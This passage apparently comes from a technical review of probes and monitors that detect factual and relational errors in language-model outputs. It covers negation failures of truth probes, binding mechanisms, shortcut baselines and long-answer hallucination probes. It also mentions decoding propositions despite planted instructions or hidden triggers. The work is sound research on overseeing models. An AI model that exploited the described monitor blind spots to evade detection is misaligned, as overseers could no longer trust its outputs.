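| InternVL3-8B | 93% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78% |

*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on ordinary questions about images and on negated versions of the same questions. Accuracy was substantially lower on the negated versions. As models got larger, accuracy on these first fell further and then recovered.

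### Wrong captions that a blind model can reject

A model can reject some incorrect captions, such as "the grass is eating the horse", without seeing the image, because they describe implausible scenes. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this shortcut with two text-only models, one that rates whether a sentence is plausible and one that checks grammar. Each model chose the caption it rated higher. On 9 of 10 tasks from existing benchmarks, including ARO, these text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

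This happened because simple programs had written the wrong captions by swapping, replacing or shuffling words, which left many of them absurd or ungrammatical. Hsieh and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions, and people removed any that fit the image. To balance the set, they computed how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the correct caption was in each pair. They then discarded pairs until every combination of these two gaps was as common as its reverse, in which the wrong caption has the same advantage. After that, both blind models scored about 50%, which is chance.

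The models were still weak on relations after this repair. The table gives the best result among the 17 CLIP models for each type of wrong caption.

| Change to the caption | Best CLIP model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 97% | 100% |
| Replace an attribute | 88% | 99% |
| Replace a relation | 75% | 97% |
| Swap two objects | 67% | 99% |
| Swap two attributes | 75% | 100% |
| Add an object | 93% | 99% |
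| Add an attribute | 86% | 99% |

CLIP models are good at detecting a wrong object but much worse at detecting when the right objects are in the wrong roles. People worry that monitors show the same pattern. The shortcut objection does little to weaken this finding, because shortcuts make a test easier and CLIP models failed anyway.

The objection does cast doubt on good results, especially after training on similar examples. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to reject captions with swapped words. It scored 94% on the old kind of swap, compared with 69% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 76% on SugarCrepe's swaps, compared with 71%. It had apparently learned mostly to recognize text scrambled by a program. Goyal and Durrett's link detector, which did far better on artificial swaps than on a real model's errors, may have had the same problem.

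Generative models can use shortcuts too. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) tested three open models on a benchmark with three answer options, using either the real image or a plain gray one. The models scored 55% to 59% with the real image and 37% to 47% with the gray one, where chance is 33%. On the main set of questions about parts and wholes, InternVL3-8B scored 90.3% with either image. General knowledge was enough to answer these questions, even though they appear to test relations in a picture.

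### Tests with text alone

A vision-language model may process the caption correctly but the image incorrectly, a source of error that text monitors don't have. Two benchmarks from 2019 avoid this problem by using only text.

PAWS, by Zhang, Baldridge and He, tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. It includes pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on ordinary paraphrase data scored below 40%, worse than random guessing. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised accuracy to 85%.

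HANS, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. BERT, then among the best text encoders, did very poorly on such cases. It had been trained on a standard dataset in which a sentence usually does follow from another that shares most of its words.

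These results come from old, small models, but they are instructive because the models had enough information to do better. BERT processes both sentences together and computes a vector for every token in context, so it had what it needed to distinguish who paid whom, but little in its training data required it to make that distinction.

Larger language models still make errors on negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested six of them on prompts with and without a negation. Averaged over several possible answers, Qwen2.5 was right on 92% of the affirmative prompts and 64% of the negated ones. A separate measure of sensitivity to negation was above 95% for all six models. The negation evidently affects the computation, but often not enough to change the answer.

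### Which caption errors are hardest to detect?

In all these tests, people or programs made up the wrong texts. For HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues collected mistakes that models actually make. They had ten models describe photographs and five others draw pictures from descriptions. People then judged about 104,000 sentences and found 16,800 that didn't match the image. They also marked the wrong words and sorted the errors into types, including object, attribute, number, relation, location and direction (such as a person facing left instead of right).

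The detectors were vision-language models that scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for correctness. On captions from eight of the models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average AUC, at 0.80, followed by GPT-5 at 0.78. A CLIP model trained specifically for compositionality had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. Errors by strong models were harder to detect. GPT-5-mini had an AUC of 0.91 on Winoground and 0.92 on ARO, but 0.82 on ShareGPT's captions, 0.70 on GPT-4o's and 0.64 on GPT-5's.

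Direction and number errors were the hardest, in that detectors gave sentences containing them the highest average scores for correctness. Relation errors didn't stand out in the same way. This doesn't quite establish that detectors are worse at catching direction or number errors, because the comparison uses only wrong sentences. A detector might also give unusually high scores to correct sentences about numbers, and it could then still tell correct sentences from wrong ones.

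For HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to each sentence, and wrong sentences tended to be more probable than correct ones. They used random images to isolate the effect of the language, but the trend was similar with the right images. A monitor that treats low probability as a sign of error would therefore rank many errors as less suspicious than correct sentences, which is consistent with the poor result of negative log-likelihood on RAGTruth.

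The other result concerns finding the wrong words. Saito and colleagues told four models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark the error. Even for the best model, only 24% of the marked spans overlapped reasonably well with a span that people had marked. Some of the mismatch may reflect arbitrary choices by the annotators, but a model that is good at judging sentences can clearly be bad at locating the error, which is what a token-level monitor is supposed to do.

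### Single facts and composed relations

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, tested whether models do worse when they have to combine facts about space, as they should if composition itself were the main difficulty. The model judges whether the images support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. Some claims depend on a single fact, such as whether one object is behind another. Others require combining two facts, such as inferring that the cup is left of the book because the cup is left of the lamp and the lamp is left of the book. Each true claim is paired with a false one that differs by a single edit, and pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model judges both claims correctly. Random answers would get about 11%.

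| Model | Single facts | Two-fact chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42% | 41% |

Of the 17 models, 15 did better on the chains. This doesn't show that combining facts is easier than reading one, because the two sets contain different kinds of relation, and in a single photograph a model might compare the cup with the book directly and skip the lamp. Zhang and Lu also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the scores probably understate what these models can do. Still, the results count against the idea that a claim gets harder to check just because it has more parts.

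They also ran a small counting test on 80 scenes. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 reported a starting count from the images and got 60% to 65% right, and the larger models were no more accurate. In a separate request, the models worked out the count after two changes described in words. The 9-billion-parameter model gave the right starting count in 100 of 160 cases but got the final answer wrong in 50 of those. When the prompt supplied the starting count, it got all 50 right.

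This last result matters for monitors because a model that can report a fact when asked may not use it in a different task that depends on it, such as scoring an output.

### From captions to output monitors

We can infer very little from CLIP's scores about what a probe on a language model will miss. CLIP learned to match whole captions with images, and its training rarely rewarded attention to word order. A language model learns to predict the next word, which constantly depends on word order. The word after "the grass was eaten by the" is probably an animal, and the word after "the horse was eating the" is probably a plant. This kind of training produces the hidden states that a probe reads. Generative models also score far above CLIP on most of these benchmarks, so they often contain the information needed to judge a relation. However, most of those scores come from models that judge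 a whole sentence on request, so they are evidence about what a monitor could use and don't show that any existing monitor uses it.

The reason for CLIP's failure may be more relevant to output monitors than the failure itself. CLIP could do well in training by recognizing objects, so it learned little else. A probe trained mostly on invented names could likewise do well by recognizing those names, even if the hidden states also contain the relations. This is only an analogy until someone tests such a probe on relational errors. If the analogy holds, different labels would help, as new training examples did for PAWS.

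HANS and PAWS are closer to the case of separate taggers. LettuceDetect reads a source and an answer together, much as BERT reads the two sentences in HANS. If nearly all the unsupported passages in its training data contained words missing from the source, it could learn to flag new words and would then miss an answer that rearranges the source's words. Errors like "highest 75%" in RAGTruth discourage this shortcut, and how much a tagger relies on it depends on how common such errors are.

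The lesson about shortcuts applies directly to monitors. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on swapped sentences and it catches 90% of them. If a plausibility model that never receives the source document catches 85%, the test mostly measures how odd the swapped sentences sound. The developer can run this check whenever the monitor is supposed to compare an answer with a source, but the result is harder to interpret for claims about the world in general. A model that rejects "Alexander the Great taught Aristotle" may have learned who taught whom, or only that "taught Aristotle" is an unusual phrase. Sentences that sound equally natural with the names swapped, such as a claim that one little-known colleague hired another, would separate these explanations better.

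## Probing studies: negation, comparison and binding in hidden states

CLIP learned little about word order because its training seldom rewarded it. A probe on a language model could likewise miss relational errors because its training seldom rewarded detecting them, or because the hidden states lack the necessary information. To find out which, researchers train new probes on negated statements, comparisons or counts and test whether any can separate true statements from false ones.

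Probing experiments can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that information is present in a hidden state, meaning that some function of the state, however complicated, recovers it. Different texts almost surely give different states, so this can hold whether or not the model has computed which text is true. A stronger claim is that the information is linearly readable, meaning that a weighted sum of the state's numbers recovers it. The strongest is that a deployed monitor detects the information, which requires that the weights learned from the monitor's own training labels recover it at the layer and token where the monitor is applied.

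### Truth probes and the word "not"

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes an early truth probe that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023. They fed true and false statements on six topics into two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B, and trained small neural networks to classify the statements as true or false from the models' hidden states. They tried five layers between the 16th and the 32nd and tested each network on a topic left out of its training data.

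Holding out a topic changes the subject of the statements but not their form. Several later papers report that the probes failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated versions of the statements. Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude that models do not track truth. Their paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, argues that a system often needs to track the truth to achieve other goals, and that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

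Marks and Tegmark tried adding the negated form of each statement to the training data. Their preferred probe subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones, then scores a new statement by how far its state lies along the resulting direction.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared the published accuracies of these probes with a baseline classifier that uses no language model and learns only from short runs of words and letters in the training statements. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. If this baseline does as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the language model computed anything.

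| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| cities and negated cities | negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The "cities" statements have the form "The city of Paris is in France", and the Spanish ones give the English meaning of a Spanish word. When the training data included negations, the probes classified almost all the negated Spanish statements correctly, although their training data contained no Spanish and the wording baseline was at chance. When the training data didn't include negations, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model misclassified most of the negated city statements. So that model's states contained a linearly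 readable signal that accounts for negation, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements didn't use it.

The test on negated cities is slightly biased against the probes. It contains the same city and country pairs as the training set, with every label reversed, so anything a classifier memorized about a pair lowers its score. Memorization brought the wording baseline down to 0.35, while a simpler, linear version, which memorized less, scored 0.47.

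Marks and Tegmark also checked that their probes weren't just measuring how probable a text is. They trained another probe on unrelated passages that ended in either the model's most probable token or its hundredth most probable. That probe did well on the Spanish statements, where probable statements are usually true, but worse than chance on sets where they are usually false. Probes trained on cities together with negated cities did not have this problem on the negated Spanish statements.

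A probe can classify well without finding the direction that the model uses. To test this, Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the hidden states of false Spanish statements and measured how far the model's verdict moved toward "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as for a true statement. With LLaMA-2-13B and training on statements about cities and their negations, the difference of averages scored 0.85 and logistic regression, the more usual way to fit a linear probe, scored 0.33, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. This matters even for a monitor, which only has to classify, because a direction that merely correlates with truth in the training data is more likely to fail on other text.

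### Two directions that trade places

In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure on negation with two directions in the hidden states. One direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not the sentence contains "not". The other also separates them, but true and false statements switch sides when the sentence is negated.

A little algebra shows what follows. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. If g is the first direction and q the second, the part of the hidden state that depends on truth is roughly

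t·g + t·p·q

Truth is association times polarity, so t·p is the association, such as whether Paris and France belong together. The direction q therefore encodes whether the things in a sentence belong together, while g encodes whether the sentence is true.

Among affirmative sentences, true and false statements differ by 2(g + q), so a difference-of-averages probe trained on them points along g + q. Among negated sentences they differ by 2(g − q). If g and q are perpendicular, the probe's score separates true from false negated sentences by an amount proportional to

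(g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

If q is longer than g, the probe ranks negated statements backwards. If they are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if g is longer, it ranks them correctly. The same formula accounts for a change across layers that Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. The axis separating true from false statements about cities and the axis for their negations pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were at right angles around layer 12 and lined up in later layers.

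Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this change layer by layer. They trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the hidden state at the final full stop of 1,116 affirmative city statements. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The probes from the middle layers handled negation well, even though they were trained on the same affirmative statements.

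The lengths of the two directions change as the algebra requires. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 g accounted for more than q. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed feature of how models store truth.

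Testing only on affirmative statements can lead to choosing the wrong layer for a probe. Probes at layers 4 and 20 do equally well on these statements, but the one at layer 4 would get negated statements wrong. A few dozen negated statements in the validation set would reveal the problem.

### Is the model or the probe to blame?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that probes fail on negation mainly when the model itself has no consistent representation of truth, and that Levinstein and Herrmann misidentified the cause. They trained four types of probe, including Azaria and Mitchell's network, on affirmative statements from six topics and tested them on the negated versions.

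| Model | Topics with AUC above 0.5 on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

In all but the weakest models, the choice of probe made almost no difference, so a better classifier would not have helped much. Bao and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the same probes on statements about animals. The probes' AUCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the original probes were detecting something the model had learned.

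But an AUC above 0.5 is a weak criterion for success, because a monitor that scores 0.55 on negated statements meets it and is barely better than chance. Bao and colleagues also probed only one layer of each model, the one where the separation between true and false statements was largest relative to the variation within each group. This was layer 12 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 for the instruct version. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong at layer 12 of the instruct model, which makes it about the worst layer for testing whether a probe trained on affirmative statements generalizes to negated ones. Some of the failures that Bao and colleagues attribute to the 8B model may therefore be due to the choice of layer.

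Model strength seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Marks and Tegmark's probe on LLaMA-2-70B did worse on negated statements about cities than their probe on the 13B model. If a model has no usable representation of truth for negated claims, the developer of a monitor needs a different model or a separate checker. If the problem is the probe's layer or training data, the developer only needs to retrain the probe, which takes little computing.

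Probes had less trouble with other combinations of statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, then tested whether they could detect the truth of whole sentences that joined two statements with "and" or "or". Every type of probe had an AUC above 0.5 on every topic, and results were better for "and" than for "or" on three topics.

### Larger, smaller and the order of the numbers

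The comparison statements in Marks and Tegmark's data are sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", with numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. We learn almost nothing from a probe trained on some "larger than" statements and tested on others, because Garg's wording baseline gets 99% of them right. The baseline only has to learn that a high number before "larger" suggests a true sentence and a high number after "than" suggests a false one.

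With "smaller than", the same cues indicate the wrong answer, so the baseline gets every statement wrong. The probe on the 13B model was right on 7%. Reversing its answers would have made it right on 93%, so the hidden states clearly encoded the order of the two numbers. The probe had learned to detect that order regardless of which comparison the sentence made.

The 70B model's score of 55% is harder to interpret. It is much better than 7%, but still close to chance for detecting false comparisons. A mixture of the two directions, one for which number is larger and one for whether the sentence is true, could produce this score.

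By contrast, a probe trained on both kinds of comparison classified 97% of the Spanish statements correctly in both models, a task where neither the order of numbers nor the wording could have helped. Adding the opposite comparison evidently makes the probe track something closer to truth. But when Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the 13B model's states, its effect on false statements was smaller after training on both comparisons (0.26) than after training on "larger than" alone (0.71). They could not explain why.

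All of these sentences include the two numbers being compared. For "The Nile is shorter than the Danube", the model has to recall both rivers' lengths before it can compare them, so good results on "sixty-one" and "seventy-four" may not carry over.

### Counts

Poulis and colleagues tested counts with statements about lists of cities. One of them begins "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" and then names five cities, of which only Dortmund and Munich are German, so it is true. The model has to recall where each city is and then count the matches. The probes were almost perfect on statements about where a single city is, so recall alone isn't the obstacle.

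With two cities in the list, probes were again almost perfect from fairly early layers. Poulis and colleagues suspect a shortcut, since "exactly 2" of two cities means both. Performance drops as soon as the list has three cities, where the shortcut no longer works, and lists of four or five are only slightly harder. At layer 25, a probe trained on five-city statements had an AUC of 0.82 on other five-city statements, compared with 0.57 for a probe trained on two-city statements.

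Suppose the scores of true and false statements follow two bell curves of equal width. At a 10% false-positive rate, a monitor with an AUC of 0.82 would then catch about 50% of the false counts, which is useful. A monitor with an AUC of 0.57 would catch about 15%, which is close to chance, even though its training examples also began with "Exactly 2 of the following cities".

Probe performance declined similarly on arithmetic as the number of operations grew. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", transferred well to facts, with a mean AUC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated ones and pairs joined by "and". So at least in the later layers, one direction can work for both arithmetic and geography. But a probe trained on two-operation equations had an AUC below 0.65 on equations with three.

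Poulis and colleagues did not check how often the models could count correctly. A weak probe score could mean that the model never computed the count, or that it stored the result in a form that a linear probe on the last token can't read. Their harder statements are also longer, and their models had at most 9 billion parameters.

Some false counts, such as "Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes", may be recognizable without counting, because a model can learn "two" as a fact about Curie just as it learns that Paris is in France. If so, probes should detect such errors much more easily than errors in counts over a list, but the city statements don't test this.

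### How a model records who goes with what

All the probes so far classify each statement as true or false, and the model might know the answer from training. Many relational errors involve a document the model has just read, where knowledge from training doesn't help. If the document says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the model has to keep track of which person lives in which country.

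Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied exactly this case. One of their texts puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where each of them lives. They proposed that the model attaches a label to each name and each country, and that a name and a country from the same pair get matching labels. In simplified form,

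state at "Alice" ≈ Alice + c₁, state at "France" ≈ France + b₁

state at "Bob" ≈ Bob + c₂, state at "Thailand" ≈ Thailand + b₂

where c₁ matches b₁ and c₂ matches b₂. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

They first replaced the hidden state at one country with the state from a different text, and the model answered as if the new country belonged to the same person. They then swapped the positions of the two countries while leaving the rest of their states alone, and the answers hardly changed. The pairing therefore did not depend on where a country appeared in the text.

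The most direct test exchanged the labels. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference b₂ − b₁ by averaging over 500 examples, which cancels out the effects of particular countries. They then added it to the state at the first country and subtracted it from the state at the second. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model gave each person the other's city. Exchanging the labels on the names had the same effect, and exchanging both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

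The labels also partly carried over between tasks. With three people and three countries, where chance accuracy is 0.33, labels estimated from the original task gave an accuracy of 0.88. Labels from other tasks gave 0.80 (fruits), 0.71 (coloured shapes) and 0.47 (short biographies). The mechanism worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model binds things differently.

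A token-level monitor can't use b₂ as a sign of error, because b₂ only means "second pair" and appears at "Thailand" whatever the model later writes about Bob. If the model then writes "Alice lives in Bangkok", the monitor has to detect that the answer pairs people and places differently from the source. A probe that reads only the source token "Thailand" can't do this, since the error doesn't exist yet. A probe on the answer can do it if the model has already compared the two pairings and encoded the conflict in its hidden states, which these experiments did not test. Otherwise the monitor has to compare the pairings itself.

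### Assembling statements from separate readings

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) introduces a tool that makes part of this comparison possible. Given a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the tool extracts the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the model's hidden states.

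The method begins with ordinary probes. One probe finds the tokens that refer to names and identifies each name, and others do the same for occupations, countries and so on. At this stage the probes produce only a list (Greg, nurse, Laura, physicist), which would be the same if Laura were the nurse and Greg the physicist.

The next step uses the labels that Feng and Steinhardt had discovered. Feng and colleagues looked for a binding subspace, a small set of directions in which the states of things that belong together are similar. In simplified form, the similarity of two tokens with states h₁ and h₂ is

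s = (Bh₁)·(Bh₂)

where B keeps only the binding directions. Suppose "nurse" has a similarity of 0.8 to "Greg" and 0.1 to "Laura", and "physicist" has 0.2 and 0.9 (the numbers are invented). The method then links "nurse" to Greg and "physicist" to Laura, and it adds the relation WorksAs because the attributes are occupations.

The similarity multiplies numbers from one token's state by numbers from the other's. A single-token linear probe can't do this because it only multiplies each number by a fixed weight. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) found a related pattern in DINOv2, a vision model whose summary vector describes several objects at once. Linear probes were worst at recovering which features belonged to the same object, while probes that could multiply pairs of entries in the vector recovered much of what deep networks could. This is only indirect evidence about text models,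 but it suggests that binding can be present without being linearly readable.

Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple English templates, but the probes still worked on texts rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. The decoded statements also matched the text when the model's answers didn't, whether the cause was instructions planted in the text, hidden triggers trained into the model, or gender bias. If the probes decode WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and the model answers that Greg is a physicist, a monitor can flag the mismatch even though both occupations appear in the source.

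*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a more accurate way to read such links. The method uses the state at an attribute, such as "female", to predict which entity in the text has that attribute. In the gender-bias setting, its accuracy was 0.95 for one group of examples and 0.94 for the other, above the averages reported for the earlier binding method. The output is an index, such as "second entity", so a monitor still has to look up the entity's name and compare the name-attribute pair with the answer.

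The method covers only relations that researchers have trained it to detect. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that researchers need to know the true state of affairs in a domain to train the probes, and that the probes can't produce a proposition nobody anticipated. A monitor for a hospital could have probes for patients, drugs and doses, but a general chatbot makes claims about too many relations to prepare probes for them all. The decoded statements also describe the text the model read, so they can't show that the text is wrong.

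### Facts that change as the text goes on

Nobody moves in the experiments on Alice and Bob, but many errors in event order arise because something changes partway through a text. For example, when Alice and Claire swapped positions on the football field, the model lost track of one of them.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2." It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents.

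They trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's hidden state at that final "the". One set of probes predicted which box each object was now in. For objects mentioned in the text, its accuracy stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12). A second set predicted only whether an object was in Box 1, the box in question, and its accuracy was close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). A third set easily detected whether the text had mentioned an object.

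Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information about one box when the text makes clear which box matters, rather than keeping an up-to-date record of every box. The probes couldn't recover a box's updated contents from the instructions that changed them, and they did worse at the full stop after the last instruction than at the final "the".

This partly helps monitors. A phrase like "Box 1 contains the" begins a claim as well as posing a question, so the relevant information becomes readable just before the model names an object. A monitor could compare that object with what the probe finds. But a monitor that scanned only the source text for a complete record of the boxes would find very little.

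The information in hidden states can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that the model handles "remove" by suppressing the object in its answers about all boxes, not just the one it left. They used this finding to predict new kinds of mistake, which the model then made. In such a case, the monitor and the model would rely on the same wrong information, so comparing them would reveal no error.

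*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), an older study, seems to conflict with these findings. It reports that linear probes can read the current properties and relations of entities from the hidden states of two models, BART and T5, as a text unfolds. In one experiment, the text describes beakers of coloured liquid and then a series of changes to their contents. The probe averages the hidden states at the words that give a beaker's initial contents and reads the final contents from that average.

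The encoders of BART and T5 process text in both directions, so their states at early words can reflect changes described later. CodeLlama processes text from left to right, so its state at "the peach is in Box 1" can't reflect an instruction that comes afterwards. The two results are therefore compatible. They also suggest that taggers such as LettuceDetect, which process text in both directions, could use information about later changes in the states at earlier words, which a streaming probe doesn't have. However, nobody trained LettuceDetect to track such changes.

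### The model's own answers

Most truth probes are trained on sentences written by researchers. A deployed monitor has to check text that the model generates, where errors are less regular and the wrong word may be anywhere in a long answer.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct, and compared probes at different tokens. The signal was concentrated at the tokens of the exact answer. For example, if a model is asked who wrote *Emma* and replies "The novel was written by Charlotte Brontë, one of three literary sisters", the exact answer is "Charlotte Brontë". Probes at those tokens detected errors better than probes at the end of the reply.

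This seems to favour monitors that concentrate on names. But a question also determines which word in the answer is wrong. If a model is asked who hired Ben and wrongly answers "Carl", the error is at "Carl". If the model writes "Carl hired Ben" unprompted in the middle of a biography, there is no exact answer for the probe to read. Orgad and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show where to look for relational errors in long text.

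They also found that probes trained on one task often did poorly on others, and they concluded that models have no universal code for truthfulness. Poulis and colleagues cite similar results from Liu and colleagues, whose probes failed on other tasks when trained on only one but generalized better after training on more than 40 datasets. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a 2025 study, applied probes, including Azaria and Mitchell's network, to altered versions of statements and concluded that the separation between true and false depends on a superficial resemblance to familiar text.

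The surrounding prompt also affects how well a probe works. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the direction that separated true from false became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy when the question was added. A chat assistant's output follows a system prompt and a conversation, so a probe trained on bare sentences about cities may miss errors there that it catches in the laboratory.

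### Finding out why a monitor misses a relation

A developer whose monitor misses relational errors can use the same methods to find the cause. The easiest test is to train a new linear probe on relational errors, at the same layer and token, and evaluate it on relations that weren't in its training data. If the new probe works, the information was already readable there and the problem was the monitor's training labels. Probes trained mainly on fabricated entities could easily have this problem.

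If the new probe fails, the developer can try probing other layers or the full stop after the claim, or use a probe that compares two tokens. A probe that works at a later layer would suggest the pattern that Poulis and colleagues found with negation, while one that works on pairs of tokens would suggest binding. If none of these probes works, the model may not have the fact at all. The developer can reasonably check this by asking the model directly, although a correct answer would show only that the model can produce the fact when asked.

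Each successful result also needs a control. Bao and colleagues' random weights show whether a probe could have learned the task without the model's training, and Garg's wording baseline shows whether it needed the model at all. The statements should also include opposites, such as "hired" and "was hired by", "before" and "after", or "won" and "never won". Otherwise a probe can score almost perfectly by using the association between two names or the order of two numbers, and the developer won't find out until the monitor is run on a sentence that reverses them.

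## Probes trained to flag fabricated entities in long answers

Obeso and colleagues built probes in 2025 that learned from labels on names, dates, numbers and citations. The probes find many of the errors in long, detailed answers, but such narrow labels might make them miss relations that the hidden states contain. Obeso and colleagues write that many factual errors are relational and that this limits what their method can reliably identify. However, their labels are broader than the word "entity" suggests, and some of their results are hard to explain if the probes only recognize invented names.

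### Labels from a model with web search

To get long answers with many errors, Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information. They generated about ten times as many new requests on specialist topics, famous people, research citations and court cases, and told each language model to include as many names, numbers and dates as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in every answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

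A person who checked 50 of these entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In a second check, a language model planted 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes, in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 16% of the entities that had no planted error. It correctly labeled every span it picked out that overlapped a planted error, so it missed the other 175 errors only because it never picked out those words to check. Errors in a verb or a "not" seem especially easy to miss this way, because Claude was looking for entities.

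### Training the probes

The linear probe reads the hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The other probe adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices that modify the layers below the probe. The adapters can change the hidden states to make errors easier to detect, whereas a linear probe has to use the hidden states as they are. In principle, a LoRA probe could learn to compute something like the product of association and polarity if its training rewarded that.

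The adapters also change what the model writes. They lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 71% to 63%. Adding a training penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities kept accuracy at 71%, and the probe still had an AUC of 0.89.

Both kinds of probe learn by minimizing a loss with two parts:

(1 − ω) · Σ wᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

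The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over the labelled spans. The maximum is the highest token score in the span. CE is the cross-entropy, which is −ln p for an error and −ln(1 − p) for a correct item. The weight wᵢ is 10 inside a labelled span and 1 outside, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training.

Suppose the false span is "born in 2002" and the probe gives 0.9 to "02" and 0.1 to "born", "in" and "20". Before weighting, the first part of the loss is about 7.0, mostly because of the three low scores. The second part is only 0.1, because one high score is enough. Training therefore starts by raising the scores of all tokens in a false span and ends by letting the probe concentrate on the most informative one.

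This helps with relational errors in one respect, because if Claude labels a whole false clause, the second part of the loss doesn't require anyone to decide which word is wrong. By the end of training, the part that penalizes high scores outside the spans also has no weight, so the probe is no longer trained to keep its score low at the full stop after a false claim.

### Results on long answers

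The table shows the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B on each test set, followed by recall at a 10% false-positive rate. The probes were not trained on HealthBench, which contains medical questions, or on MATH, which contains mathematics problems.

| Test set | Best uncertainty score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench | 0.65, 24% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
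| TriviaQA | 0.84, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| MATH | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The short trivia questions are easier partly because Obeso and colleagues kept only those that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five. On long answers, even the better probe misses more than a quarter of the labelled errors while flagging one in ten correct entities.

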